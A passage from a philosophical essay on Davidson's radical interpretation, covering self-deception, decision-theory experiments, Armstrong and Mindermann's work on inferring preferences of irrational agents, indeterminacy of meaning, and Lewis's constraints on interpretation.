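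Davidson applied this idea to self-deception in *Deception and Division*. Carlos has failed his driving test twice, his instructor has been discouraging, and he knows that the evidence points to another failure. This thought is painful, so he has a motive to make himself believe that he will pass. He dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner, turns his attention away from the unfavourable evidence, and comes to believe that he will pass. If he then forgot that evidence, he would be consistent again. In the cases that interested Davidson, Carlos does not forget it, because his awareness that he will probably fail keeps him working to maintain the happier belief.

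In an extreme case, an interpreter may have to say that Carlos believes he will pass and also believes he will not. But she should never credit him with the single belief that he will both pass and not pass. Davidson thought that nothing a person could say or do would be good enough evidence of such a belief. The boundary in Carlos's mind keeps the two beliefs apart and also isolates the principle that one should believe what one's total evidence supports.

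Davidson called these boundaries aids to describing irrationality coherently, and he did not think that introspection could discover them. Saying that there is one in Carlos's mind mostly restates the fact that he has not put his two beliefs together. This shows that an interpreter can describe him without contradicting herself, but a psychologist would still need to explain why he has not put them together.

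Davidson also admitted that dividing the mind works against charity, since it lets an interpreter attribute conflicting beliefs that she should avoid attributing under that principle. He thought the conflict was a matter of degree, and he gave no list of principles that every thinker must obey. Carlos's two beliefs contradict each other only because they concern the same test, and they can concern the same test only if he has the same large stock of ordinary beliefs about tests in both parts of his mind. If his confusion spread to those beliefs, it would no longer be clear that he had any belief about a driving test.

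### The Stanford experiments

Long before he wrote about irrationality, Davidson tried to measure how coherent people's choices are. He ran an experiment at Stanford University in the spring of 1954 with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) reported the results in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, and the experiment became the basis of their 1957 book *Decision Making*. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the subjects were nineteen male students, who each received two dollars to gamble with.

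The experimenters needed an event that the students would think exactly as likely to happen as not. A coin did not work, because in pilot sessions many subjects preferred to bet on heads. So they made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and found that subjects did not mind which syllable they bet on. They could then measure desirabilities much as Ramsey had proposed.

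They gave a loss of 4 cents a desirability of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a desirability of 1, then looked for the amounts that each student valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5. One student valued a gain of about 11 cents at 3. The experimenters offered him a choice between two bets:

- He loses 4 cents on one syllable and wins x cents on the other.
- He wins 6 cents on one syllable and 11 cents on the other.

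Since the syllables are equally likely, he should be indifferent when −1 + des(x) = 1 + 3, so des(x) = 5. He chose the riskier bet when x was 18 or more and the safer one when it was 14 or less, so the amount he valued at 5 lay between 14 and 18. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have taken the riskier bet only if x was more than 21, since −4 + 21 = 6 + 11.

The experimenters then checked whether the amounts they had found for a student fitted his other choices. If a check failed, they counted it against the whole pattern rather than against the choice being checked, because any of the earlier choices might equally have been the inconsistent one.

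Fifteen of the nineteen students passed, and only three of them could have been choosing by average winnings alone. The experimenters also used three different sets of prizes to measure seven students' credence in one result of a fair die with four possible results. The three measurements were consistent for five of the seven, and four of these five had a credence slightly below the correct 1/4.

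Of the four students who failed, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. When the experimenters retested eight students days or weeks later, the new range for an amount overlapped the old one in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions came from one foreign student who had some difficulty with the language, so he may have misunderstood the bets rather than changed his preferences.

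These results show that most of the students chose coherently when the stakes were a few cents and the bets were simple. But in 1955, when Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students bets with classical records as prizes, many of the students' preferences were circular. Moscati thinks this was probably because the records seemed too similar to them. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958) starts from the observation that people do not always make the same choice when they face the same options again.

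Davidson later concluded that whether people follow the basic principles of decision theory is not really an empirical question. His example is someone looking for a house to rent. She prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each difference in rent is small. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because that difference is big enough to matter. Davidson imagines telling her that this is irrational, and her replying that those are his standards, not hers. He decided that he should never have asked whether she ought to accept the principles, because anyone who has beliefs and desires already follows them most of the time. Someone who breaks them therefore departs from her own standards.

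If so, the Stanford results could hardly have counted against Davidson's view. Even if all nineteen students had failed, he could have said that the experimenters had misunderstood how the students saw the bets. The foreign student's case suggests that this is a real possibility, because choices can depend on how an experimenter words the options. That was one reason Davidson combined decision theory with a theory of meaning.

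### Reasoning badly and still having beliefs

Some violations of decision theory are too regular to be random mistakes. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between a bet with a higher chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize. Later, the same people named a price for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other bet. This happened in three experiments, which varied whether people named buying or selling prices and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

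Suppose Kurt chooses a 90 per cent chance of €4 over a 30 per cent chance of €12, but prices the first bet at €3.50 and the second at €4.50. If a price is the amount he finds exactly as good as the bet, his preferences run in a circle:

90% chance of €4 > 30% chance of €12 = €4.50 > €3.50 = 90% chance of €4.

No assignment of desirabilities fits this, yet we still understand Kurt. Slovic and Lichtenstein suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, which would explain why large prizes raise their bids. We can accept this explanation only because we already take Kurt to want money, to understand the bets, and to prefer €4.50 to €3.50.

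Psychologists have also found that people make mistakes in logic. In an experiment that Ludwig describes, subjects see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, C, 5 and 4. Subjects have to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. The right cards are E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many college students turn over E and 5 instead.

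A charitable interpreter might suppose that the students understand the rule differently. Ludwig notes that people often take "if" to work in both directions. When a card sharp says that a card with a certain mark is an ace, we assume that all the aces have the mark. This would explain why students turn over the 5. But if they thought that vowels always go with odd numbers and odd numbers with vowels, they should turn over all four cards, so on this interpretation they still make a mistake, though a different one. Ludwig attributes the neglect of the 4 to inattention, and says that people see the mistake once someone explains it.

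He also argues that such experiments cannot show that people are generally irrational. The experimenters can identify a mistake only if the students understood the instructions, recognised the letters and were trying to solve the problem, which takes a great deal of ordinary rationality. Ludwig quotes Ernest Sosa, who compares the inference to wrongly concluding that most people can't see just because their eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

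Stephen Stich, following Cherniak, made a more radical objection. He imagined people for whom every inference we find easy is hard, and vice versa. If such people are possible, there is no basic set of inferences that all thinkers must accept. Ludwig replies that these people could still have consistent beliefs and act sensibly, so they would not show that someone could think without being largely rational. He also doubts that they are possible, because they would need our concepts to make the inferences we find hard, and we would not say that people had the concept "and" if they could never infer "It is raining" from "It is raining and cold".

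This reply works well against a complete reversal, but less well against a partial one. A people might find a few of our simple inferences difficult and still make enough of the others for us to recognise their concepts. That fits Davidson's refusal to list principles. Thinkers may therefore have in common a sufficient amount of rationality rather than any particular part of it, and no one has said exactly how much is sufficient.

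### Separating what people want from how they pursue it

Once an interpreter allows for error, she has to decide which parts of someone's behaviour show what the person wants and which show the person's mistakes in pursuing it. Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They call whatever leads from the goal to the behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's biases and limitations.

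Suppose Kurt has two possible actions each morning, taking his umbrella or leaving it at home. He takes it when it is already raining, but leaves it when rain is only forecast. We can explain this in at least five ways:

| Kurt's character | Rewards if it is raining (take, leave) | Rewards if rain is forecast (take, leave) | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | He picks the higher reward in rain, but always ignores forecasts and leaves the umbrella. |
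| Perfectly successful | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | He always picks the higher reward. |
| Perfectly unsuccessful | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | He always picks the lower reward. |
| Without goals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | He follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards. |
| Careless and contrary | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | He picks the lower reward in rain, but always ignores forecasts and leaves the umbrella. |

Kurt might be careless and want to stay dry, or he might be careless and contrary, wanting to get wet but choosing so badly that he stays dry whenever it is already raining. Both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour.

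Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. Watching Kurt for longer would not help, since the result holds even if the observer can already predict what he would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this preference does not pick out the right interpretation. Their argument runs as follows:

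1. If a goal and a planner fit Kurt's behaviour, we can work out the behaviour by applying the planner to the goal. A program that describes the pair therefore needs only a few more instructions to produce the behaviour.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more instructions describe the perfectly successful Kurt: reward whatever he does, and pick the highest reward. The same is true of the perfectly unsuccessful Kurt and of the Kurt without goals.
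3. So each of these three descriptions is at most slightly longer than any other description that fits, including the shortest.

A similar argument applies to opposite goals. If we change the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the goal it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions. Preferring the simpler program therefore gives us little reason to think that Kurt wants to stay dry rather than get wet.

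All of this assumes a programming language in which such instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stood for the correct interpretation, but they would already need to know that interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible interpretation of a real person is much more complex than the perverse ones. They argue for this but do not prove it, and the umbrella example is too small to show it. Their main argument is that a realistic planner would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if they are wrong, simplicity does little to help us tell a goal from its opposite.

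### What charity adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of them. Davidson's principle of charity is a good candidate for such a shared assumption.

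The coherence requirement rules out both the perfectly unsuccessful Kurt and the careless and contrary Kurt. For Davidson, a belief would hardly be the belief that it is about to rain if it did not tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry take an umbrella. Similarly, if a desire reliably led Kurt away from something, it would not count as a desire for that thing. The requirement also counts against the Kurt without goals, because he would have no reasons for his behaviour, and so it would not be intentional action.

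But coherence does not rule out the perfectly successful Kurt, who is more rational than the careless one. An interpreter who wanted only to make Kurt rational would have to say that he likes leaving his umbrella at home when rain is forecast. To avoid this, she needs an assumption about what people want. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson said that we start by assuming that other people share our basic values, such as the desire for warmth and security and the wish to avoid pain. If Kurt dislikes being cold and wet as much as we do, he is probably careless.

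This assumption can be wrong in a particular case, and it is not always enough to show what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, given the odds, that Bob has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases because her beliefs about Bob's cards also differ. An interpreter could learn more by seeing what she does when she knows what he holds.

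Wrong assumptions matter most when someone acts on another person's behalf. A common method in inverse reinforcement learning treats people as noisily rational, meaning they usually choose well but sometimes slip at random. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Kurt leaves his umbrella at home on nine out of ten mornings when rain is forecast, the method infers that leaving it is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than taking it. A machine that relied on this inference would leave the umbrella at home for him. The inference is wrong because Kurt makes the same mistake nearly every time, and the method allows only for random slips.

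Some researchers have therefore built particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, into their models and inferred them together with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call a 2019 proposal, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a promising first attempt. Its model starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. It can reveal that Kurt neglects forecasts even if no one listed that bias beforehand, but it still has to start from the assumption that he is close to rational.

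## Whether rival interpretations disagree about a fact

An interpreter who has allowed for a speaker's biases and mistakes may still have several interpretations that do equally well. She may lack the evidence to choose between them, or there may be no fact about which is right. Julius Caesar had some number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, though nobody knows how many and probably nobody ever will. But Shakespeare never gives Hamlet a blood group, so there is no answer to whether it was A or B.

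Quine thought that asking for the one correct translation is like asking about Hamlet's blood. Suppose one translator renders "gavagai" as "rabbit" and another renders it as "undetached rabbit part", meaning a part, such as an ear, that is still attached to the animal. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of it, so the speaker's assents fit both translations. Quine's argument that no fact decides between them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to his physicalism, runs roughly as follows:

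1. If there are facts about a subject, the physical facts settle them. For example, the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules settles its temperature.
2. The physical facts that bear on translation are facts about how speakers are disposed to respond to sentences.
3. Those facts fit more than one translation.
4. So no fact makes one of these translations right and the others wrong.

The second step is the questionable one, and it resembles Davidson's premise that an interpreter's evidence determines all the facts. Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that both philosophers believed that only the way people use a language determines what its words refer to.

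But Davidson did not think that indeterminacy made beliefs or meanings any less real.

### The comparison with temperature

When a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 32 and a Celsius thermometer reads 0, both readings give the same temperature. We can convert the Celsius number to Fahrenheit by multiplying it by 1.8 and adding 32. The difference between the numbers doesn't mean that the air has no real temperature.

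Davidson compared the sentences we use to report beliefs with these numbers. When we say that Paul believes the Koh-i-Noor diamond is one of the Crown jewels, we use a sentence of ours to pick out his state of mind. A French speaker would use a different sentence for the same state, and Paul need not know either sentence, just as a stone need not contain the number that gives its weight. Sentences suit this purpose because there are infinitely many of them and they stand in the same relations as beliefs do. One sentence can entail another or be evidence for it, and each is true or false depending on how things are.

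Some of what we can say with numbers reflects only the choice of scale. Suppose the temperature was 10°C yesterday, is 20°C today and will be 25°C tomorrow. The Celsius number doubled between yesterday and today, but the Fahrenheit number went from 50 to 68, so "today is twice as warm as yesterday" reflects the Celsius scale rather than the weather. On both scales, though, today is warmer than yesterday, and tomorrow's rise will be half of today's, since the rises are 10 and then 5 degrees in Celsius, and 18 and then 9 in Fahrenheit.

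Davidson drew the general lesson that "the invariant is the fact of the matter", and he preferred to emphasise what good interpretations share. He was willing to say that there is no fact about which of them is right, as long as we were equally willing to speak of the indeterminacy of weight. He used the same point to distinguish indeterminacy from the underdetermination of scientific theories. Two theories in physics might fit all the evidence and still contradict each other, whereas measuring a weight in both pounds and kilograms produces no contradiction.

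### What the interpretations have in common

The comparison works best for remapped reference. Kurt's sentences are true in the same circumstances and have the same entailments under both theories of "Rome", and the remapping resembles a conversion formula. Both theories also allow for Kurt's ability to tell Rome from the area to its south, because they assign different things to "Rome" and to "the area 100 miles south of Rome". They differ only in what single words refer to, and Davidson thought that words have no meaning beyond their contribution to the truth conditions of sentences. Someone who thinks that Kurt's thoughts are about a city rather than a stretch of sea will reply that the comparison leaves out that fact.

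An exact formula also converts the calm interpretation of Kurt into the anxious one, but the two agree only on his preferences. If the only facts are those on which the interpretations agree, there is no fact about whether he thinks his sister is more likely to call than his landlord, just as there is no fact about whether today is twice as warm as yesterday.

That is hard to believe, since we could presumably find out which of the two visits he is more confident of. The history of temperature suggests an explanation. Ratios of temperatures meant nothing on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but better theory and wider evidence gave them a meaning when physicists introduced an absolute scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature. On the Kelvin scale yesterday's temperature was about 283 and today's is about 293, so today is roughly 3.5 per cent hotter. What two interpretations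 share is therefore a guide to the facts only if both already take account of all the relevant evidence. The two interpretations of Kurt do not, because they use only his preferences.

The case of Vera, who calls emeralds "blue", is harder because the choice of interpretation affects whether her belief about their colour is true. Davidson acknowledged this, but it makes his comparison with temperature scales harder to sustain, since whether water will freeze outside doesn't depend on whether we use Fahrenheit or Celsius. He would have to say that whether Vera is right, like whether one thing is twice as warm as another, has no answer until we choose a scheme. That is acceptable for a shade near the border between blue and green, but it would be much less so for most of her beliefs.

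The villager who calls Anna "maku" is even harder to fit into the comparison with measurement. No formula converts the interpretation on which he thinks she is feverish into the one on which he thinks she is cursed, and the two explain his suspicion differently. *Measuring the Mental*, which defends the comparison, concludes that the indeterminacy of meaning comes largely from an indeterminacy in rationality. This conclusion fits the case well, since the two interpreters disagree about which departure from reason is worse. But it also makes interpretation less like measuring temperature, which doesn't involve weighing truth against coherence.

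Rawling's general objection is that what counts as the belief that p on one scheme may count as the belief that q on another, and these are different beliefs. He thinks that only dispositions to move in certain ways in certain circumstances stay the same across all schemes. Beliefs would then be mere devices for keeping track of behaviour, a view called instrumentalism. This would be awkward for Davidson, who held that beliefs and desires cause our actions. Rawling's point is a reason not to treat every difference between interpretations as a difference of scale, but interpretations often share more than dispositions, as those of the calm and the anxious Kurt do.

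### Whether the reports contradict each other

Ian Hacking raised a logical objection, which Gross discusses. In Vera's case it begins with the truth conditions that the two interpreters give for the same remark:

- "That emerald is blue" is true if and only if the emerald is green.
- "That emerald is blue" is true if and only if the emerald is blue.

Together these claims entail that the emerald is green if and only if it is blue. It is green and not blue, so at least one of the interpreters must be wrong.

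Davidson replied that a truth theory is always a theory for a particular language. Vera's remark is true in a language where "blue" covers the colour of emeralds and false in one where it does not. We can take her to be speaking either language if we adjust the rest of what we say about her. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig object that her language would then be identical with two languages that differ from each other, which is impossible. Gross answers that someone who believes in indeterminacy should deny that any one language is *the* language she speaks. This seems the right thing for Davidson to say. It removes the contradiction, just as writing "F" and "C" after the numbers removes the apparent conflict between the thermometers. But it also means we cannot ask whether Vera's remark was true without specifying a language.

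A scheme of interpretation is also harder to label than a temperature scale, because people can agree about the numbers on a scale before they measure anything. If two interpreters both report that Vera believes emeralds are blue, whether they have made the same report depends on what each means by "blue", and they can discover that only by interpreting each other. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson called this perhaps the most significant limitation of his theory, because we cannot check our own standards of interpretation against anything independent of them. He did not think this made interpretation subjective. Nobody can test whether the standard metre bar is a metre long, either, and he thought our idea of objectivity itself came from communicating with other people.

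Lepore and Ludwig also argue that different sets of numbers can record the same temperatures only because the numbers have more structure than the temperatures do. But an interpreter may speak the same language as the person she interprets, and a language cannot have more structure than itself. Gross doubts that the extra structure is necessary. We can use the corners of one square to label the corners of another. Even if neighbouring corners must get neighbouring labels, we can give the first square a quarter, half or three-quarter turn and get a different labelling that is just as good. Neither square has more structure than the other. Several labellings work because a square is symmetrical, so Davidson needs languages to have similar symmetries, and the remapping of reference suggests that they do.

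### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett accepted indeterminacy but thought that Davidson made beliefs too real. When we take what Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it should, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs. When we take this stance, we detect a pattern in the behaviour. The pattern is real because it lets us describe and predict the behaviour much more briefly than by listing every movement, even if there are some exceptions.

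Two such patterns can compete. Suppose Ruth attends some of her office's weekly meetings and misses others. One colleague thinks she dislikes long meetings and stays away when she expects one. Another thinks she dislikes Tom and stays away when she expects him. Each explanation fits 45 of the last 50 meetings, with different exceptions. Next week's meeting will be short and Tom will be there, so the first colleague expects Ruth to attend and the second expects her to stay away. Dennett thought that two interpretations could differ this much, even in their predictions, without any deeper fact establishing which described the person's real beliefs.

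Davidson replied that attitudes yield predictions only when combined with a psychological theory about how they lead to action. The same attitudes yield different predictions under different theories, so a difference in predictions does not show that the attitudes conflict. That is correct, but it hardly helps with Ruth, because her colleagues disagree about whether she dislikes Tom, whatever they predict. A better reply is that they need more evidence. They could see whether she avoids Tom at lunch, or ask her. Dennett needs a case in which the interpretations still differ in substance after all such evidence has been considered. The villager may be one, and if so, it fits Dennett's account more easily than it fits a comparison with temperature scales.

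Davidson also objected that patterns are abstract, like centres of gravity, and that abstract things have no effects, whereas beliefs make people do things. He suggested saying instead that a person has a belief by exhibiting a certain pattern, which doesn't make the belief any less real. This brings him close to Dennett on whether beliefs are real. They still disagree about how often good interpretations conflict, since Davidson thought Dennett had given no reason to believe that we would lack objective grounds for choosing between them.

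### Searle's objection and first-person authority

In 1987 the American philosopher John Searle argued against indeterminacy by appealing to the speaker's point of view. An observer might be unable to tell whether a speaker means rabbit or undetached rabbit part by "rabbit", but the speaker knows that she means rabbit. If she knows this, there is a fact about what she means that the observer's evidence doesn't establish.

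Davidson agreed that people generally know what they mean and think. He called this presumption "first-person authority". It allows for mistakes, as when someone has an unconscious wish. But it is stronger than the authority of an eyewitness, because a person always has a special claim to be right about their own attitudes, while an eyewitness who proves unreliable can lose all credibility.

Davidson's explanation begins with a speaker who says, "Wagner died happy," where both the speaker and a listener know that the speaker holds this sentence true. The speaker knows what the sentence means, and so knows which belief it expresses. The listener has to work out what it means, and could get it wrong. Davidson then had to explain why we may presume that speakers know what they mean. He imagined two people with no language in common who have to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do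 is use a limited set of sounds consistently for things the listener can also see. If the speaker manages this, the sounds generally mean what the speaker intends, and if not, nobody can interpret them. Either way, the speaker's words don't have meanings that the speaker generally gets wrong.

Lepore and Ludwig object that an interpreter's need to assume something does not explain why it is true. They add that much of our self-knowledge concerns thoughts we never express. For example, someone may know that they intend to leave a party early without having said so, and it is unclear how the account of "Wagner died happy" would cover this. These are good reasons to doubt that Davidson fully explained first-person authority. But to answer Searle, he only needs to show that first-person authority is compatible with indeterminacy.

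Gross explains how rival interpreters can both accept that a speaker knows what she means. Suppose Vera says, "By 'blue' I mean blue." One interpreter takes her word "blue" to cover the colour of emeralds, and the other gives it its usual meaning. Each reads the word the same way both times it occurs, so her statement is true on either interpretation and gives no reason to prefer one. The same goes for Searle's statement that he means rabbit and not undetached rabbit part. An interpreter who reinterprets "rabbit" will reinterpret the rest of the sentence to match, so it will still come out true.

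Davidson denied that thinking involves objects, such as propositions, that are before the mind. He thought the objection was tempting because people mistakenly suppose that to have a thought is to have such an object before the mind and to see clearly which one it is. If that were so, two interpretations that named different objects could not both be right, and the thinker would know which one was wrong. But the sentences we use to identify a thought are not present to the thinker, so there is no further question about which sentence the thinker "really" has in mind.

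Searle could reply that he knows which thought he is having, not just that a certain sentence is true, and that the strange interpretation gets the thought wrong. But as Gross points out about a similar argument from Lepore and Ludwig, this assumes that self-knowledge can favour one of two interpretations that both fit all of an interpreter's evidence. Davidson's view entails that it cannot, so the reply assumes what it has to prove. Davidson's answer does too, because it relies on his premise that an interpreter's evidence exhausts the facts.

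Other realists about belief, such as Jerry Fodor, argue in the opposite direction. Fodor took it as obvious that people have definite thoughts, and concluded that a theory on which they do not must be false. The strength of this argument depends on the example. Kurt very plausibly either does or doesn't think his sister is more likely to call than his landlord, but one further comparison would settle that. He also very plausibly thinks about Rome and not about the sea, though Davidson can reply that both theories capture the same thought. In the case of the emeralds, the interpretations do seem to attribute different thoughts, but it is much less obvious that a fact about Vera decides between them. The argument would be strongest in a case where the interpretations clearly attributed different thoughts and it seemed clear that one must be right, even though all the evidence fitted both.

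### What we can say when the best interpretations differ

If the facts are what all the best interpretations share, a cautious interpreter should assert only what is true on all of them and deny only what is false on all of them. Here is how that would work if the evidence about Kurt and Vera really had run out:

| Statement | One interpretation | The other | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt would rather see his sister than his landlord. | true | true | assert |
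| Kurt thinks his sister likelier to call than his landlord. | false | true | neither assert nor deny |
| Vera is wrong about the colour of emeralds. | false | true | neither assert nor deny |
| Vera is wrong either about the colour of emeralds or about how other people use "blue". | true | true | assert |

The last verdict is a little odd, because we may assert that Vera is wrong about one thing or the other even though there is no fact about which one. We ordinarily expect an "or" statement to be true because one of its parts is true. An interpreter who follows the rule behind that verdict has to give up this expectation.

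Before she can apply the rule, she also has to judge when two reports describe the same belief in different words. Taken word for word, the unusual theory of "Rome" credits Kurt with a belief about an area 100 miles south of Rome, not with the belief that Rome is a city in Italy. If we treated this as a real disagreement, under the rule we could not say that Kurt believes Rome is in Italy. Davidson would treat it as a change of scale and use the ordinary theory, which is easier and is what everyone expects.

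An interpreter who needs to say more can specify which scheme of interpretation she is using, as we specify a temperature scale. For example, she can say that Vera is wrong about emeralds if we give Vera's word "blue" its usual meaning. Often she will not need to specify a scheme. If Vera asks a shopkeeper for blue paint, both interpretations imply that she will be satisfied with paint the colour of emeralds.

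## Whether more than behaviour is needed to fix beliefs

When two interpretations fit equally well with everything Kurt says and does, Davidson concludes that no fact decides between them. But what Kurt believes might also depend on facts beyond his behaviour, such as what there is in the world for him to think about, how his brain produces his behaviour, or how he came to be the way he is.

### Lewis's six constraints

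Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more to go on than Davidson had in his essay of the same title. Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the forces he exerts, the light and sound that reach him, the charges of his particles, his past, and what he would have done in other circumstances. From these she has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones, and did not suppose that anyone could actually carry out the task. He assumed that two people with exactly the same physical facts could not differ in their beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that Davidson restricts the interpreter to behaviour, while Lewis's approach leaves room for internal mechanisms.

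Lewis listed six constraints on an interpretation of Karl:

- Charity, in a form close to the principle of humanity: one way of learning from evidence should lead, at least roughly, from our experience to our beliefs and from Karl's experience to his. One set of basic values should likewise lead from our beliefs to our desires and from his beliefs to his.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the movements his body makes.
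- Truthfulness: if a sentence of Karl's is true only when a lion is present, he should want to utter it only then, and should expect the same of other speakers.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules should yield the truth conditions of his sentences.
- Manifestation: Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes.
- The triangle principle: Karl should have the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

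Lewis thought that Davidson's early method gave too much weight to speech, and too little to other behaviour, as evidence of belief. He preferred to work out a speaker's beliefs and desires first, by making sense of all their physical movements, including those involved in speech, and only then to work out what their words mean. Dresner made a similar complaint about Davidson's later theory.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He agreed with Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what single words refer to, so in 1974 he would have let both theories of "Rome" stand. He also accepted that when no interpretation fits every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The villager who calls Anna "maku" seems to be such a case. But Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints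 perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. He wrote that if someone proved they could, that would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is no argument against someone who accepts the indeterminacy, but it explains what he did when he found such a case himself.

### One will and two opposite wishes

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that fit with a person's evidence and behaviour is not enough to rule out perverse interpretations. An interpretation of a person, Karl, gives each possible course of events a credence and a value. If two courses of events are the same in everything Karl would ever observe or do, exchanging their credences and values changes neither their total credence nor the sum of credence times value. The exchange therefore makes no difference to how good any action looks to Karl, whatever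 evidence he receives. Enough exchanges turn a sensible interpretation into a perverse one that fits equally well.

Suppose Kurt can sign a will that leaves his money to his sister, or leave it unsigned. He will never observe how she fares after his death. The credences below are those he would have in each outcome if he acted in the way described:

| Kurt's action | His sister after his death | Sensible: credence | Sensible: value | Perverse: credence | Perverse: value |
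|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signs | prospers | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| signs | is ruined | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| does not sign | prospers | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 | −10 |
| does not sign | is ruined | 0.6 | −10 | 0.4 | 10 |

On both interpretations, signing is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and not signing is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so Kurt signs. On the sensible interpretation he expects signing to help his sister, while on the perverse one he wants to ruin her and expects signing to do it.

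Even if Kurt has been kind to his sister for years, that does not rule out the perverse interpretation, which changes only what he wants for her after his death. Asking him does not rule it out either, because if he says "I want her to be happy when I'm gone", an interpreter can take "happy" to mean happy during Kurt's lifetime and miserable afterwards.

These wishes are opposites, so we cannot treat them as one wish measured on two scales. It is also very hard to believe that no fact about Kurt decides between them. Fodor's argument that people obviously have definite thoughts is much stronger here than it was for Vera and her emeralds.

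### Natural contents

Lewis concluded that interpretation needs a further constraint, on what people can easily think about. Some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Being green is less natural, but much more natural than the invented property of being grue. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All else being equal, the better interpretation is the one on which people's thoughts are about more natural properties. Kurt therefore believes that emeralds are green, not that they are grue, and he wants his sister to prosper, not to prosper until he dies and then be ruined.

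Lewis used the same idea to solve a puzzle that Saul Kripke had drawn from Wittgenstein. Suppose Kurt has never added a number greater than a million. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition unless one of the numbers is greater than a million, in which case it gives 5. Everything Kurt has done fits both operations, and he may give up when he meets a larger number. Lewis answers that quadding involves doing something different with large numbers, so addition is the more natural thing to intend and is the default interpretation. Kurt could still intend to quadd, for instance to tease philosophers, but something he said or thought would have to count in favour of that interpretation.

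Davidson might reply that his principle of charity excludes the perverse wish, because interpreters assume that other people share their basic values. That works if the interpreter wishes her own relatives well after her death. But she judges others by her own standards, so an interpreter who thought in terms of grue would be entitled to attribute such thoughts to everyone. On Lewis's view she would be wrong, because which properties are natural doesn't depend on her or on Kurt.

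The constraint also affects what words refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hilary Putnam that any further rule meant to fix reference would only add more words, whose reference would be just as open. Lewis replied that the constraint concerns the things we refer to and does not depend on our stating it. He compared a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not where the chunk does, so Bruce is the better candidate for what a name refers to. For the same reason, Rome is a better candidate than a Rome-shaped patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea.

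Preferring natural contents does not rule out several other rival interpretations. Vera's "blue" might or might not extend to the colour of emeralds, and neither range of shades is clearly more natural. Whether Kurt is interpreted as calm or anxious, his beliefs are about the same four visitors, so naturalness favours neither interpretation. If he is interpreted as wanting to get wet and choosing badly, his desire is as natural as the desire to stay dry. For the villager, "feverish" probably picks out a more natural property than "under a curse" does, but the interpreter still has to weigh naturalness against other considerations, and Lewis did not say how much each should count.

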